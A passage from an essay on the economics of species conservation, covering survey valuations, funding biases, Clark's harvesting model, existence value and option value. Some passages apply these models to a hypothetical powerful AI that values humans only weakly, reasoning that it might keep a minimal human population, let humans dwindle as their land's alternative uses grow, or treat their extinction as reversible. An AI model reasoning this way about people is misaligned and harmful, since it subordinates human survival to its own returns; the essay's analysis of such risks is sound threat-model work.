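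The difference between the motives matters for the bears because a donor who wants only the warm glow of giving has no reason to check whether the money helped. A survey that counts both motives may measure people's welfare correctly but still overstate how much of their concern depends on what happens to the bears.

Embedding also means that the prices for single species can't simply be added together. The US government lists roughly 1,700 American species as endangered or threatened. At $414 each, saving all of them would cost a household about $700,000, more than eight years of a typical income. At $106 each, the average for species without charisma, the total would be about $180,000.

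Even with the payments spread out, the total would be implausible for typical Americans. At about $21 a year for each species, a household would pay $35,000 a year, over two fifths of its income. If it instead gave up 1 percent of its income, $840 a year, for all the species together, each one would get 49 cents a year, equivalent to a single payment of about $10.

Defenders of the surveys never said that the answers could be added together, since people who say $414 are answering as if that species were the first to be funded. A whale in the news may get about $414, but a moss that comes up midway through a long budget meeting probably won't get its $10.

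### Buying the newts or selling them

The figures so far are all for willingness to pay. In the pond example, the neighbor would pay up to $500 a year to keep the newts but, if she owned the pond, would want at least $900 to let them go. Real gaps are often wider. In 2002 John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies and found that willingness to accept averaged about seven times willingness to pay. The ratio was highest for goods that people don't normally buy and sell, such as wild species. In a 2014 review, Tuncel and Hammitt found a typical ratio of a little over three, partly because they used a kind of average that gives less weight to extreme results.

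Limited wealth explains only part of the gap, which also appears with things that anyone could afford. In one experiment, researchers gave some people a coffee mug and others a large chocolate bar, then offered each person a swap. Most people in both groups kept what they had. People seem to mind losing a thing more than they enjoy gaining it.

Critics take the gap as a sign that the answers don't reflect stable preferences. Defenders reply that a large gap is reasonable when nothing can replace what someone would lose, such as a species. Both sides could be partly right, since the gap appears even with mugs, which people can buy again, and is larger for things that money can't replace.

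With a gap this large, a species' survival can depend on who holds the rights to its habitat, even if how much people care about it stays the same. Suppose that the neighbor would pay $100 for the newts and accept no less than $700, and that the wheat would bring in $300. If the farmer has the right to drain the pond, she won't stop him, because her $100 is less than he would make from the wheat. If she has the right to keep it wet, he can't buy that right from her, because her $700 minimum is more than the wheat would bring in.

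The pond's owner can value the newts in two ways. If she thinks of them as something she might lose, she would need $700 to make up for losing them. If she thinks of the wheat money as already hers, keeping the newts looks like an expense of $300 a year, and she is willing to spend only $100. A stronger party that regards all the land as its own is likely to think in the second way. It would see whatever it leaves to a weaker species as a gift, even if the species was there first.

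Surveys usually ask what people would pay, rather than what compensation they would accept, because the answers are lower and easier to defend in court. The lower figure may also be a more realistic guide to how a powerful owner would behave.

### Whether some number is better than none

In the early 1990s the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency then writing the rules for oil spill damages, asked a panel of experts whether these surveys were reliable enough to use. Two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, led the panel, which heard from both sides. In its 1993 report, the panel called embedding perhaps the most important internal argument against the method, and said that a survey would be unreliable if the answers didn't respond adequately to the size of the damage.

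Yet the panel did not reject the method. It recommended asking people to vote on whether to pay a stated price, reminding them of other things they could protect, and testing whether they would pay more to prevent more damage. It judged surveys that followed its guidelines to be about as reliable as market research for a new product, or as other evidence of damages that courts accept. Bishop stresses that the panel wanted to assess each survey on its merits.

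Twenty years later, after the Deepwater Horizon spill, the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published three articles on the question. Jerry Hausman, who had edited the research that Exxon paid for, called his "From Dubious to Hopeless". He argued that hypothetical bias, embedding, and the gap between what people would pay and what they would accept had all persisted through two decades of work. He thought people largely make up their answers, so a government would do better to rely on informed experts than on the survey figures.

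Carson replied that without surveys, officials have no figure for what the public would pay to protect a wild place. They may then in practice count its value as zero, or a few people may decide on everyone's behalf. He thought economists should stop trying to discredit the method and work on improving it. Catherine Kling, Daniel Phaneuf and Jinhua Zhao reviewed the evidence on each kind of test and reached a view closer to Carson's. They concluded that in most cases a carefully constructed number was now more useful than none.

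Much of this quarrel is about whether a court should make a company pay $2.8 billion, and the exact figure matters more for that than for the safety of a species. The $414 could become $138 if people exaggerate by a factor of three, about $10 if they have to share a small budget among 1,700 species, or $2,900 if they regard the species as theirs to lose. All of these are above zero, and it would be surprising if the true figure were not. In all 83 of Murphy and colleagues' comparisons, people paid something on average when the money was real, though in one case it was only seven cents. Even $10 from every American household would come to $1.3 billion.

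No correction of this kind resolves the problem with the birds, though. If people feel as good about saving 2,000 birds as about saving 200,000, a larger budget won't necessarily save more of them. A protector who feels this way and can choose how many to save has good reason to choose 2,000, because it costs less.

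## How much is spent, and on which species

If every American household paid $10 to save one species, they would raise $1.3 billion, far more than most species get. *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (Guenard, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) draws on records of 14,566 conservation projects that governments and nongovernmental organizations funded over 25 years. Those projects cost about $1.93 billion in total, across all the species they covered.

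Part of the difference may be that people exaggerate in surveys. But people can also care as much as they claim and still not pay.

### Why people who care may not pay

A species' survival is a public good, meaning that everyone who wants the species to exist benefits, whether or not they paid for it. Suppose fifty neighbors care about the newts, and the farmer rents out the pond in plots for $10 a year each. Each neighbor would pay at most $1 a year to keep one more plot wet. Together they value the plot at $50, but no neighbor will rent it alone, because she would pay $10 for something worth $1 to her. If all fifty split the rent, each would pay 20 cents and be 80 cents better off, but each would do better still if the others covered her share.

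Each neighbor in this example could truthfully tell an interviewer that she would vote for a $1 tax to save the plot, as long as everyone had to pay it. The oil spill surveys asked about this kind of tax, so their results can be accurate and still poorly predict what people give voluntarily.

Spending on nature fits this account. According to *State of Finance for Nature 2026*, a report from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the world spent $220 billion in 2023 on "nature-based solutions", which are projects that protect, restore or manage ecosystems in ways that also help people. Governments provided $197 billion of this. Philanthropists gave $271 million, about 0.12 percent of the total and 60 percent less than two years earlier. The largest private item, $7.1 billion, came mainly from developers legally required to compensate for the damage they cause. UNEP left out spending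 by environmental charities, partly to avoid double counting, so voluntary giving is probably higher than $271 million, but it would have to be more than 700 times higher to match government spending.

Taxes solve the free-rider problem, but someone has to get them passed. Suppose ending a subsidy for draining wetlands would be worth $2 to each of 130 million households and cost each of 1,000 farms $100,000. In total, the households would gain $260 million and the farms would lose $100 million. Yet hardly anyone would spend a day lobbying for $2, while each farm would have good reason to help pay for a lobbyist. UNEP similarly explains that governments find harmful subsidies hard to cut because powerful industries benefit from them and resist. Cutting them can also raise prices for ordinary consumers.

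Sometimes most of the cost falls on a single landowner. Resources' *The Economics of Endangered Species* describes "shoot, shovel, and shut up", in which a landowner who finds an endangered animal kills it before the government can restrict the use of her land. The public's concern for the species then gives her a reason to kill the animal. The article recommends paying landowners who report and protect such animals, and penalizing those who harm them.

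Donors have also tried to make wild places fund their own protection through tourism, the sale of Brazil nuts or the search for new drugs. This would avoid the free-rider problem, since a tourist who doesn't pay can't visit. But donors have spent millions of dollars on dubious projects of this kind, according to *The Price of Biodiversity* in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

### Thirty dollars of harm for each dollar of help

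UNEP compares the $220 billion with $7.3 trillion of finance that harms nature, a ratio of more than 30 to 1. Subsidies make up $2.4 trillion, and almost half of that is for fossil fuels. The other $4.9 trillion is private loans, bonds and share purchases in industries such as electricity, oil and mining.

Neither figure measures concern for species. The $220 billion includes $66 billion for sustainable farming, forestry and fishing, and about $30 billion for treating wastewater and reducing pollution. Only $82 billion is domestic government spending on biodiversity and landscapes, and some of that probably pays for parks that people enjoy visiting.

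The $4.9 trillion figure depends on a rule of thumb. UNEP used a database called ENCORE, which rates each type of business on 13 kinds of pressure on nature, such as water use and toxic pollution. UNEP used the number of high ratings to decide how much of the money going to that type of business to count as harmful.

| Pressure ratings | Share counted as harmful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At least one "very high" or five "high" | 90% | Extracting crude oil |
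| Two to four "high" | 60% | Making tobacco products |
| One "high" | 30% | Making plastics |
| None | 0% | Spinning and weaving textiles |

UNEP acknowledges that these thresholds are "not empirically derived". It also adjusted the percentages to bring the total close to the $5 trillion in its previous report, so the agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation. When it varied the percentages at random within a set range, the average total barely changed. Small errors in the percentages therefore probably matter little, but the test doesn't show that 90 percent is roughly right for oil. The ratings are also the same everywhere and ignore what a company does to limit its damage.

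The total could also be too low, because it leaves out harm that companies cause through their suppliers and money that governments spend directly on things like dams.

Even an accurate ratio would be a poor guide to how much people care about animals. Someone who spends $2,000 a year on electricity and $60 on wildlife has a ratio of 33 to 1, but she is paying for light and heat, and would probably prefer that no animals were harmed. A better test would be how much extra she would pay for electricity that didn't harm them.

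The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to nature. When energy prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine, governments protected households from the increase, and fossil fuel subsidies reached $1.78 trillion in 2022. They fell to $1.13 trillion the next year, which is the main reason the ratio fell from about 38:1 to 33:1. The drop doesn't show that people had started to care more about nature.

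The larger figure, $7.3 trillion, shows the scale of the ordinary business that species have to survive. Animals lose their homes to it even though few of the people responsible for it wish them any harm.

Lack of money is not the main obstacle. UNEP estimates that meeting international targets on climate, biodiversity and land would take $571 billion a year by 2030, about half a percent of the world's income. The required increase of $351 billion is about 15 percent of what governments spend on harmful subsidies. *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage* argues that the world has more than enough resources to conserve its threatened species but may lack the will to provide them. The example of the fifty neighbors suggests that willingness might not be enough unless people can also find a way to pay together.

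### The species that get the money

Guenard and colleagues' figures are closer to a measure of concern for particular species. The $1.93 billion is about $77 million a year. *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025), a University of Hong Kong news release about the study, puts this at 0.3 percent of NASA's annual budget. Butler (2025) reports in *The bias in saving nature* that, by the study's estimate, properly reducing the risk of extinction would cost about $4 billion a year.

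Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species* reports that vertebrates received 82.9 percent of the money. Plants and invertebrates each got 6.6 percent, and fungi and algae together got less than 0.2 percent. Amphibians make up about a quarter of all threatened vertebrate species but received less than 3 percent of the funding.

The money is also concentrated within each group. More than a thousand species of lizards and snakes are threatened, but 87 percent of the money for reptiles went to the seven marine turtle species. In *Toward a more effective funding model for conservation*, Hughes, Cannicci and colleagues (2025) report that 92 percent of mammal species received nothing. Elephants alone got more than $73.5 million for research, more than all 12,000 reptile species combined. In some regions elephants have now filled the available habitat, and wildlife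 managers have resorted to contraception.

Just over half of the money went to projects that each focused on a single species. According to Faunalytics' *You Win Some, You Lose Many*, 47 species received nearly 40 percent of this single-species money, or about $350,000 a year each. About 94 percent of the species known to be threatened received nothing, while 29 percent of the money went to species of "least concern", the category for those at low risk of extinction. Gray wolves and brown bears, both in that category, were the subject of more than 500 projects.

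Some of this spending may be more sensible than it looks. Wolves are safe worldwide but have disappeared from many places where people might want them back. A reserve for elephants can also shelter little-known frogs. The study counted only documented projects aimed at species, so it missed much of the work on habitats and by local groups, and it left out private foundations. *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* also relied on documented work. It found that conservation work was insufficient or absent for 58 percent of threatened land species, but could not determine whether those species were being neglected or the work was missing from the databases.

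Other gaps in the records probably make the neglect look smaller than it is, because a threatened species that nobody has assessed isn't counted among those without funding. Biologists have assessed the extinction risk of less than 1 percent of the insects they have described. The number of species listed as threatened rose from about 24,000 in 2018 to 46,000 in 2025, partly because assessors had looked at more of the neglected groups.

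Guenard and colleagues also found no link between how much money a species received and whether its population was growing. This is only weak evidence that the money is wasted, because funders may choose species already in trouble, just as the patients who get the most medicine are often the sickest.

### Salmon, grizzlies and skinks

The United States has unusually detailed records because the Endangered Species Act requires the Fish and Wildlife Service to report every year what the federal and state governments spent on protected species. Almost half of the money goes to just two kinds of fish, salmon and steelhead trout, according to *America spends $1.2 billion a year on endangered species* (Brown and Flesher, 2024).

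The $1.2 billion comes to about $9 a year for each American household. Excluding the two fish leaves a little under $5 for roughly 1,700 species, or just over a quarter of a cent per species. Wisconsin households said they would pay $8 a year for the striped shiner alone. The spending figures leave out what landowners and loggers lose when the law restricts their use of a forest, which may be much more than governments spend. But they suggest that even a public that can tax itself spends very little on most species.

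Charm alone does not explain how much is spent on salmon. *Return(s) on investment*, a study of the Columbia River Basin in the Pacific Northwest, puts federal spending on the basin's protected salmon and steelhead at $8.2 billion over 40 years. The Bonneville Power Administration, which sells electricity from federal dams, accounted for 43 percent, and the Army Corps of Engineers, which runs many of the dams, for another 27 percent. The dams obstruct the fish, and people also catch and eat salmon, so much of the spending on salmon, the largest item in the American budget for endangered species, probably has little to do with valuing a species for its own sake.

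For the other species, appearance seems to matter a lot. The economists Metrick and Weitzman (1996), in *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, analyzed which species the government chose to protect and how much it spent on each. Overall, "visceral" traits, such as a species' physical size and how far people regard it as a higher form of life, mattered much more than "scientific" ones, such as how endangered it was and how few close relatives it had.

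An earlier version of the paper, from 1994, reported that the government spent more on animals at lower risk of extinction than on those at higher risk. Harvard Magazine's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1999) gives an example. From 1989 to 1991, governments spent $12.6 million on the grizzly bear, which has healthy populations in Alaska and Canada, and less than $10,000 on the sand skink, a small Florida lizard that is the only species in its genus and was in real danger of disappearing.

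Grizzlies need far more land than skinks, so some of the difference in spending may reflect the cost of protecting them. Governments may also prefer to spend money on animals they have a good chance of saving. These explanations work less well for the decision to put a species on the protected list, because the law requires officials to make that decision on scientific grounds alone, according to the magazine Choices. Yet Metrick and Weitzman found that visceral traits influenced it too.

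In a later paper, *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation* (1998), the two economists proposed a rule for ranking species:

priority = (distinctiveness + usefulness) × (gain in the chance of survival ÷ cost)

The rule counts the pleasure people get from a species' existence as part of its usefulness. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first bracket is 100 for the grizzly and 5 for the skink. Spending $1 million raises the grizzly's chance of survival by only 0.1 percentage points, because it is already fairly safe, but raises the skink's by 10 points. The grizzly then scores 0.1 and the skink 0.5, so the rule favors saving the skink first even if people like bears twenty times as much as lizards.

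*Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* describes more recent research by Bellon, who found that a species' popularity on the internet had more effect on how much US agencies spent on it than the government's own priority ranking did.

### Liking what is like us

Harvard Magazine concluded that "we seem to like saving species that remind us of ourselves." In 2019 the biologist Aurélien Miralles and two colleagues tested a similar idea. They showed 3,500 people photographs of different living things online and asked them which ones they felt more empathy or compassion for. The longer ago a species' ancestors had split from ours, the less empathy people felt, until the scores leveled off at a minimum. The result doesn't show which features matter most, because our closer relatives share many features with us, such as expressive faces and eyes that we can read.

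Someone who cares about suffering could defend part of this pattern, because a chimpanzee can probably suffer more than a mushroom. It is harder to defend spending almost all the reptile money on turtles, or spending more on safer animals than on those in greater danger. Donors may sincerely want wildlife to exist for its own sake, but their other tastes seem to decide which wildlife they pay for, and to count against small, scaly animals like the sand skink.

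The pattern also fits Sutskever's suggestion that empathy comes from modeling others as we model ourselves. If he is right, we would expect empathy to be weaker for beings less like us. An AI whose concern worked the same way might care more about other AIs than about humans, because other AIs would probably be more like it. Humans could benefit if the AI had learned from human writing to like human things, but they would then depend on a taste they had not chosen and might not understand.

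### One owner with one budget

A single powerful agent would not have the free-rider problem. If one woman had the combined wealth and concern of the fifty neighbors, she would value each plot at $50 and rent it for $10. She could do this without waiting for anyone else to pay or winning a vote against a farm lobby. The $1.93 billion is therefore a poor forecast of what an AI that cared about humans would spend on them, and may be much too low.

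But someone with the combined wealth doesn't automatically have the combined concern. Conte and colleagues estimate that willingness to pay for a species rises only about half as fast as income. If that held at much higher incomes, a woman with fifty times a neighbor's income would value the plot at between $5.60 and $7.40 instead of $1. The plot costs $10, so she would let the farmer drain it, even though nobody is free-riding. If the newts were critically endangered, the study's higher estimate would put her value at about $85, and she would rent the plot. Both calculations assume incomes far beyond those in the data, and an AI's concern might not follow the human pattern.

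An owner's tastes also matter more when there is only one owner. Among fifty neighbors, one might like newts enough to pay for a plot of land for them, even if the others would rather save bears. Small groups of people do look after animals that large donors ignore. If a single agent owned everything and didn't care about newts, nobody else would have the money to save them. Several powerful AIs might have more varied tastes, but each could then wait for the others to pay.

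## When an agent that values a species still lets it dwindle or die out

Economists already knew that open access can destroy a species. If anyone may catch a whale, nobody gains by sparing one, because someone else will take it. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark worked out when a sole owner with no rivals can also find it worthwhile to kill every animal she owns, even if she has plenty of money and doesn't need her neighbors' help.

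Suppose she can sell a dead whale for $10,000 and earn 6 percent a year on other investments. Selling one whale and investing the money brings her $600 a year. If she leaves it in the sea, the population might gain 3 percent of a whale each year, worth $300. She earns more by killing it, and the same reasoning applies to every whale, including the last. The 6 percent is her discount rate, the return she gives up by keeping her wealth in whales.

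*Using Land as a Control Variable in Density-dependent Bioeconomic Models* (Alexander and Shields, 2002) quotes Clark's result that if a whale always sells for more than it costs to catch, and the discount rate is high enough, "maximisation of present value results in extermination of the resource".

Clark applied this to blue whales, which breed slowly. His conclusion rested on assumptions that Perrings and Kinzig (2018) spell out in *Biological Conservation and Economic Theory*. One is that the price of a whale wasn't rising fast enough to make up for the slow breeding. If the price rose by 4 percent a year, a living whale would return about 7 percent in the example above, and the owner would keep it. Another is that only the cost of finding the last whales protected them, since an owner leaves them alone if catching them costs more than they sell for.

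The number of whales at the start can also matter. If each extra whale sold in the same year fetches less than the one before, an owner with a large stock has a reason to spread out her sales. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that in this case a high discount rate leads to extinction only when the stock starts small.

A low discount rate doesn't guarantee safety either. Many species have a minimum viable population, the smallest number with a good chance of lasting. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper 1988) treats this minimum as a sharp line below which deaths outnumber births. Just above the line, the population grows so slowly that rebuilding it takes almost forever, so an owner who cares only about profit may do better to kill the remaining animals now, however low her discount rate. Careless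 hunting by earlier generations can therefore make extinction the profitable choice for a later owner, even a careful one.

### When the owner cares about the whales

Clark's owner wants only money. Suppose that she also values living whales for their own sake, and let V(x) stand for what she would give up each year to have x whales in the sea instead of none. If catching them costs nothing, the number worth keeping is the x at which

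discount rate = G′(x) + V′(x) ÷ p

Here G(x) is natural growth, the number of animals a population of x adds in a year. G′(x) is the extra yearly growth from having one more animal. V′(x) is the extra existence value the owner gets each year from one more living animal, and p is the price of a dead one. Dividing V′(x) by p gives a rate of return that she can compare with interest on money. The right-hand side is her total yearly return from sparing one more animal, and the left-hand side is her return from selling it and investing the proceeds. She lets the population grow while the right-hand side is larger and kills animals while it is smaller.

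For example, a habitat might have room for 100,000 animals, with a population that grows by 3 percent a year when it is small and more slowly as the habitat fills up. The standard formula for this pattern, called logistic growth, is G(x) = 0.03x(1 − x/100,000), so G′(x) = 0.03(1 − x/50,000), which is never more than 3 percent. So with a discount rate of 6 percent and no existence value, the owner kills all the animals.

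Now let V′(x) ÷ p = 0.10 × e^(−x/1000). The first animal's existence value to the owner is 10 percent of its price each year, and this figure falls by about 63 percent with each further thousand animals. At 1,180 animals, breeding returns 2.93 percent and existence value adds 3.07 percent, for a total of 6 percent. She therefore keeps about 1,200 animals, around 1 percent of what the habitat could hold. If the habitat was full when she took it over, she kills almost 99,000.

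She doesn't feel this as much of a loss, because in the example 1,180 animals give her 69 percent of the existence value that 100,000 would. But if the species needs 5,000 members to last, it will still die out unless she knows about the danger and cares enough to keep more.

The table shows what happens when one number changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the example | Animals the owner keeps |
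|---|---|
| No change | About 1,200 |
| Discount rate of 3% | About 3,800 |
| Discount rate of 12% | About 100 |
| Existence value ten times as high | About 3,400 |
| Price of a dead animal four times as high | None |

When the owner cares ten times as much about the species, fewer than three times as many animals survive. In the last row, the price is four times as high, so the existence value of the first animal is only 2.5 percent of its sale price. Breeding adds 3 percent, for a total return of 5.5 percent, which is less than she can earn elsewhere. She therefore kills all the animals, although she cares about the species as much as before. This happens once the price has slightly more than tripled.

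Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, adds a term like V(x) to Clark's model and concludes that extinction becomes "less likely, though it is still possible". He had mostly practical value in mind. Wheat in the American Northwest loses its resistance to a disease called rust within about five years, and breeders need wild varieties to develop new strains. A larger wild population contains more variety, so Fisher could argue that its value keeps rising with its size. Someone who only wants the species to exist doesn't have this reason to want more of it. In this respect, valuing a species for its usefulness could protect more of its members than valuing it for its own sake.

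The discount rate is a particular worry with an AI, which could have a high one without being impatient. If it could double its stock of factories every year, leaving anything to another species would mean giving up an annual return of 100 percent.

### The first whale and the next one

In the example, the existence value of a full habitat each year is about 100 times the price of one animal. Suppose the total stays the same but the owner's interest is spread more evenly across the animals. The first animal then adds only 1 percent of its price each year, and the amount added by each further animal declines over tens of thousands of animals instead of thousands. Breeding and existence value now return at most 4 percent, so she kills them all. We therefore can't predict whether any of the species will survive just from how much she values it as a whole.

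In *Marginal Valuation of Charismatic Species*, the economists Erwin Bulte and Cornelis van Kooten (1999) conclude that strict conservation and extinction can each be the best policy for minke whales in the Northeast Atlantic, given the same estimate of what people would pay to preserve them. Most surveys measure only this total value. Bulte and van Kooten want surveys to separate the value of preventing extinction, which means keeping a minimum viable population, from the value of each additional whale. If nearly all the value comes from preventing extinction, people have little reason to give up anything for a larger population.

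Van Kooten and Bulte had already done a fuller calculation in *How Much Ancient Forest Should Society Retain?* (1998), which asked how much of the remaining 3 million hectares of old forest on the coast of British Columbia the province should keep. They tried to choose assumptions that favored keeping the forest. For example, a survey had found that households in the province would pay C$136 a year to double its protected wilderness, but the calculation used C$300. After adding recreation, mushrooms and other benefits, they valued everything except timber and stored carbon at C$620.8 million a year.

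On average, logging a hectare brings in about $15,000, while the benefits of leaving it alone, including a realistic sum for carbon, total about $6,250. A government that compared these averages would log the entire forest and let new trees grow in its place.

But the first hectares a government protects are probably worth much more than the average, because people care more about having some ancient forest than about having a little extra. Nobody knew how much more, so Van Kooten and Bulte kept the total at $620.8 million and tried different values for the first hectare, with each further hectare worth slightly less.

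| Yearly value of the first hectare | Forest worth keeping (hectares) | Share of the 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 0 | 0% |
| $500 | 486,500 | 16% |
| $1,000 | 681,800 | 23% |
| $5,000 | 231,100 | 8% |
| $50,000 | 24,700 | 1% |

At $300, the value is spread so thinly that even the poorest sites are worth slightly more to loggers. At $50,000, people get everything they want from the first 25,000 hectares and have no use for the rest. The most forest survives somewhere between these two figures, but even then more than three quarters of it is logged.

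These figures show how much the result depends on an unknown number, and they are not an estimate of how much forest should be kept. A larger total value can also change the result a lot. If 200 million households elsewhere in the world each valued the forest at $10 a year, it would be worth keeping as much as 53 percent of it, but the province had no good way to collect the money.

In a later article for biologists, *Economic Science, Endangered Species, and Biodiversity Loss*, Bulte and Van Kooten (2000) describe many natural assets, including ancient rainforests and minke whales, as "inferior investments". They warn conservationists that defending nature on economic grounds might be dangerous, since the calculations may not favor conservation. They suggest a rule that sets a minimum standard of protection instead.

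### When the land is worth more than the animals

Nobody hunts New Zealand's yellow-eyed penguin. It nests under brush within a kilometer of the sea, and its numbers have fallen mainly because people cleared the brush for farmland. In the late 1990s the penguins at a reserve in Dunedin were increasing by 12 percent a year, while local landowners could earn about 6.25 percent on other investments. You could not tell from Clark's comparison of growth with interest that such a bird is in trouble.

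Clark was thinking about the sea, where people rarely want the water for anything else, but keeping an animal on land means giving up other uses of that land. Swanson (1994), in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised*, observes that most policies against extinction grew out of models of overharvesting. His own model, which Alexander and Shields describe, adds the price of land to the owner's costs. In this model, a species that breeds quickly and would be expensive to hunt can still disappear if its habitat earns more as pasture.

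Alexander has also built a model of the African elephant that includes both existence value and land. Leaving out tourism and the cost of hunting, the condition becomes

discount rate = G′(x) + (V′(x) − R) ÷ p

where R is what the land that one animal needs would earn each year in its best other use. In the example with 100,000 animals, suppose that R is 5 percent of an animal's price. The owner then keeps about 220 animals instead of 1,200. At 7 percent or more she keeps none.

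For an animal that nobody sells, like the penguin, the condition is simpler. The owner makes room for one more as long as the existence value it adds is greater than the rent on its land, so she stops where V′(x) = R. Suppose the first animal is worth $1,000 a year to her, and the value of each additional animal falls at the same rate as before. If the land each animal needs would rent for $100 a year, she keeps about 2,300 animals. At $500 she keeps about 700, and above $1,000 she keeps none.

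An AI that cared about humans would probably be in this position, since it would have no reason to harvest them. The outcome would also depend on how quickly other uses of their land and energy improved. In the example, each doubling of the rent removes about 700 animals, whether there are 2,300 of them or only 700, so a population can survive several doublings, shrinking each time, and then die out at the next one.

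Tourism value, like existence value, can stop growing as a population grows. Alexander and Shields point out that more penguins attract more tourists only until visitors are nearly certain to see one. After that, extra birds probably add nothing to ticket sales. In their model, which assumed a fixed income from tourism, the best choice was to give the Dunedin penguins less land for the time being, because the reserve had room for about 760 birds and held only about 260. They doubted that anyone could allocate land in such small steps, and thought the model was better suited to predicting whether landowners would give up on a species altogether.

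### Reasons to wait

These examples assume the owner knows exactly what the animals are worth to her. A real owner may be unsure, and she can't undo an extinction if she changes her mind. This was one of Krutilla's reasons for leaving the canyon wild, and it is the best economic argument for sparing a species that fails the tests above.

Fisher sets out the argument in a two-period model. Suppose the neighbor owns the newts' pond. Draining it now would earn her $1,000 over the next ten years, and the drained land will be worth $5,000 to her after that. The newts are equally likely to turn out to be worth $9,000 to her or nothing, and she will know which in ten years. For simplicity, these figures leave out interest.

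If she goes by averages, the newts are worth $4,500, which is less than $5,000, so she drains the pond today and ends up with $6,000. By waiting, she can keep the newts if they turn out to be worth $9,000, or drain the pond and get $5,000 if they don't. Waiting is worth $7,000 on average, which is $1,000 more than draining the pond today.

If she committed now to draining the pond in ten years, she would get only $5,000. The other $2,000 comes from being able to act on what she learns. Economists call this option value, or more exactly quasi-option value, and Fisher proves that it is never negative. An owner who replaces uncertain values with their averages will therefore tend to destroy too much, whether or not she dislikes risk.

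Waiting also costs her money. If the pond would earn $2,500 over the ten years instead of $1,000, she should drain it now, because draining now would be worth $7,500 and waiting would be worth $7,000. Waiting for information is also pointless if it couldn't change her decision. If the newts could never be worth more than $4,900 to her, she would drain the pond whatever she found out, so the option would be worth nothing.

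She also has to be able to learn without draining the pond. Fisher thinks this is usually true of wild land, since people find out what a forest contains by studying it rather than clearing it. He and the economist Michael Hanemann found that even when a small development would teach the owner about the rest of the land, ignoring what she could learn biases her toward developing everything at once.

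Allowing for uncertainty can have a large effect on how much forest is worth protecting. Van Kooten and Bulte cite a study by Jon Conrad and Donald Ludwig, who calculated what share of the remaining old forest to protect. At a discount rate of 4 percent, allowing for uncertainty raised the share from 24 percent to as much as 36 percent. At 6 percent, it raised the share from 16 percent to as much as 21 percent. In both cases, loggers would still get most of the remaining forest.

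*Forest Conservation in Costa Rica when Nonuse Benefits are Uncertain but Rising* (van Kooten and Schipper, 2002) also found that uncertainty gave the country a substantial reason to keep its tropical forest. Uncertainty mattered less, though, than whether the forest's benefits were rising over time and whether other countries paid for their share of them. An owner who expects to care more about a species in the future has a reason to keep it even if she has nothing left to learn.

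An AI that was unsure how much humans mattered to it would have the same reason to wait as the neighbor, since by acting too soon it could lose something it valued very much. But it wouldn't need to keep billions of people alive while it waited. A population just large enough to recover would let it decide later to have more, much as a few breeding pairs would for the newts. Uncertainty protects more of an old forest, because each hectare that loggers cut is a separate loss that takes centuries to repair.

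The AI's uncertainty might not last long either. Once it had learned what it wanted to know about humans, it would gain nothing more by waiting. And if it believed it could recreate them from stored records, it might not regard their extinction as irreversible.

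## What has happened to species that people value

The owner who keeps 1,180 animals is hypothetical. Real species offer a less exact test of whether being valued keeps a species safe. If it does, the animals people love most should be doing well.

To find out which animals those are, Courchamp, Jaric and colleagues surveyed 4,522 people online and 224 schoolchildren in France, Spain and England for *The paradoxical extinction of the most charismatic animals* (2018). They also recorded which animals appeared on zoo websites in the world's 100 largest cities and on the covers of Disney and Pixar films, because marketing experts presumably pick animals that people like. The table below ranks the ten most popular animals across these four sources and gives each one's category on the Red List, the catalogue of extinction risk kept by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN).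 All the figures date from 2018 or earlier.

| Animal | Number in the wild | Trend | Share of historic range left | Red List category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 3,159 | Falling | Under 6% | Endangered |
| Lion | 20,000 | Falling | 17% | Vulnerable |
| Elephants (three species) | Under 650,000 | Falling | 15–25% | Vulnerable or Endangered |
| Giraffe | 80,000 | Falling | 11% | Vulnerable |
| Leopard | Unknown | Falling | 25% | Vulnerable |
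| Giant panda | 1,864 | Rising | Under 1% | Vulnerable |
| Cheetah | 7,000 | Falling | 9% | Vulnerable |
| Polar bear | Unknown | Unknown | Varies with the ice | Vulnerable |
| Gray wolf | Unknown | Stable | About 66% | Least Concern |
| Gorillas (two species) | About 155,000 | Falling | No data | Critically Endangered |

All of the species except the wolf were threatened. Many of the threatened species also live in small, separate groups. The 1,864 pandas were spread over 33 patches of forest, or about 56 to a patch. That is 23 percent of the minimum viable population that Courchamp and colleagues used. The figure was 30 percent for tigers and 45 percent for cheetahs. Some other estimates of the minimum are ten times as high. Courchamp and colleagues were surprised to find that direct killing by people was one of the main threats to these animals.

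Some population estimates have risen. In 2022 the Red List's assessors estimated that there were between 3,726 and 5,578 tigers, although much of the increase came from better counting.

The list shows that an animal can be the most popular in the world and still lose more than nine tenths of its range. It doesn't show that popularity is useless, because all ten are large mammals that need a lot of space, and large mammals tend to do badly whether or not people like them. A fair test would compare the tiger with an equally big and dangerous animal that nobody cares about, but there are few of those to study.

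Courchamp and colleagues suggest that an animal's popularity may even hide the danger it is in. They asked 96 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, whether each of the ten animals was threatened, and on average about half of the answers were wrong, no better than guessing. The students did better on pandas, tigers and polar bears. The researchers propose that people judge how common an animal is by how often they see it, and that they constantly see these animals in "virtual populations" of pictures, toys and logos. Forty-two volunteers in France who recorded every one they came across for a week saw an average of 4.4 lions a day. In 2010, French shops sold 800,000 toy giraffes of a single brand, more than eight times the number of living giraffes in Africa.

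Courchamp and colleagues concede they can't prove that the toys cause the ignorance. It is even less clear that the ignorance causes the declines. If it did, the three animals that people know to be in danger should be doing better than the rest. The panda was, but tigers were still declining in 2018, and so were most of the polar bear populations that had been counted.

### A porpoise in the wrong net

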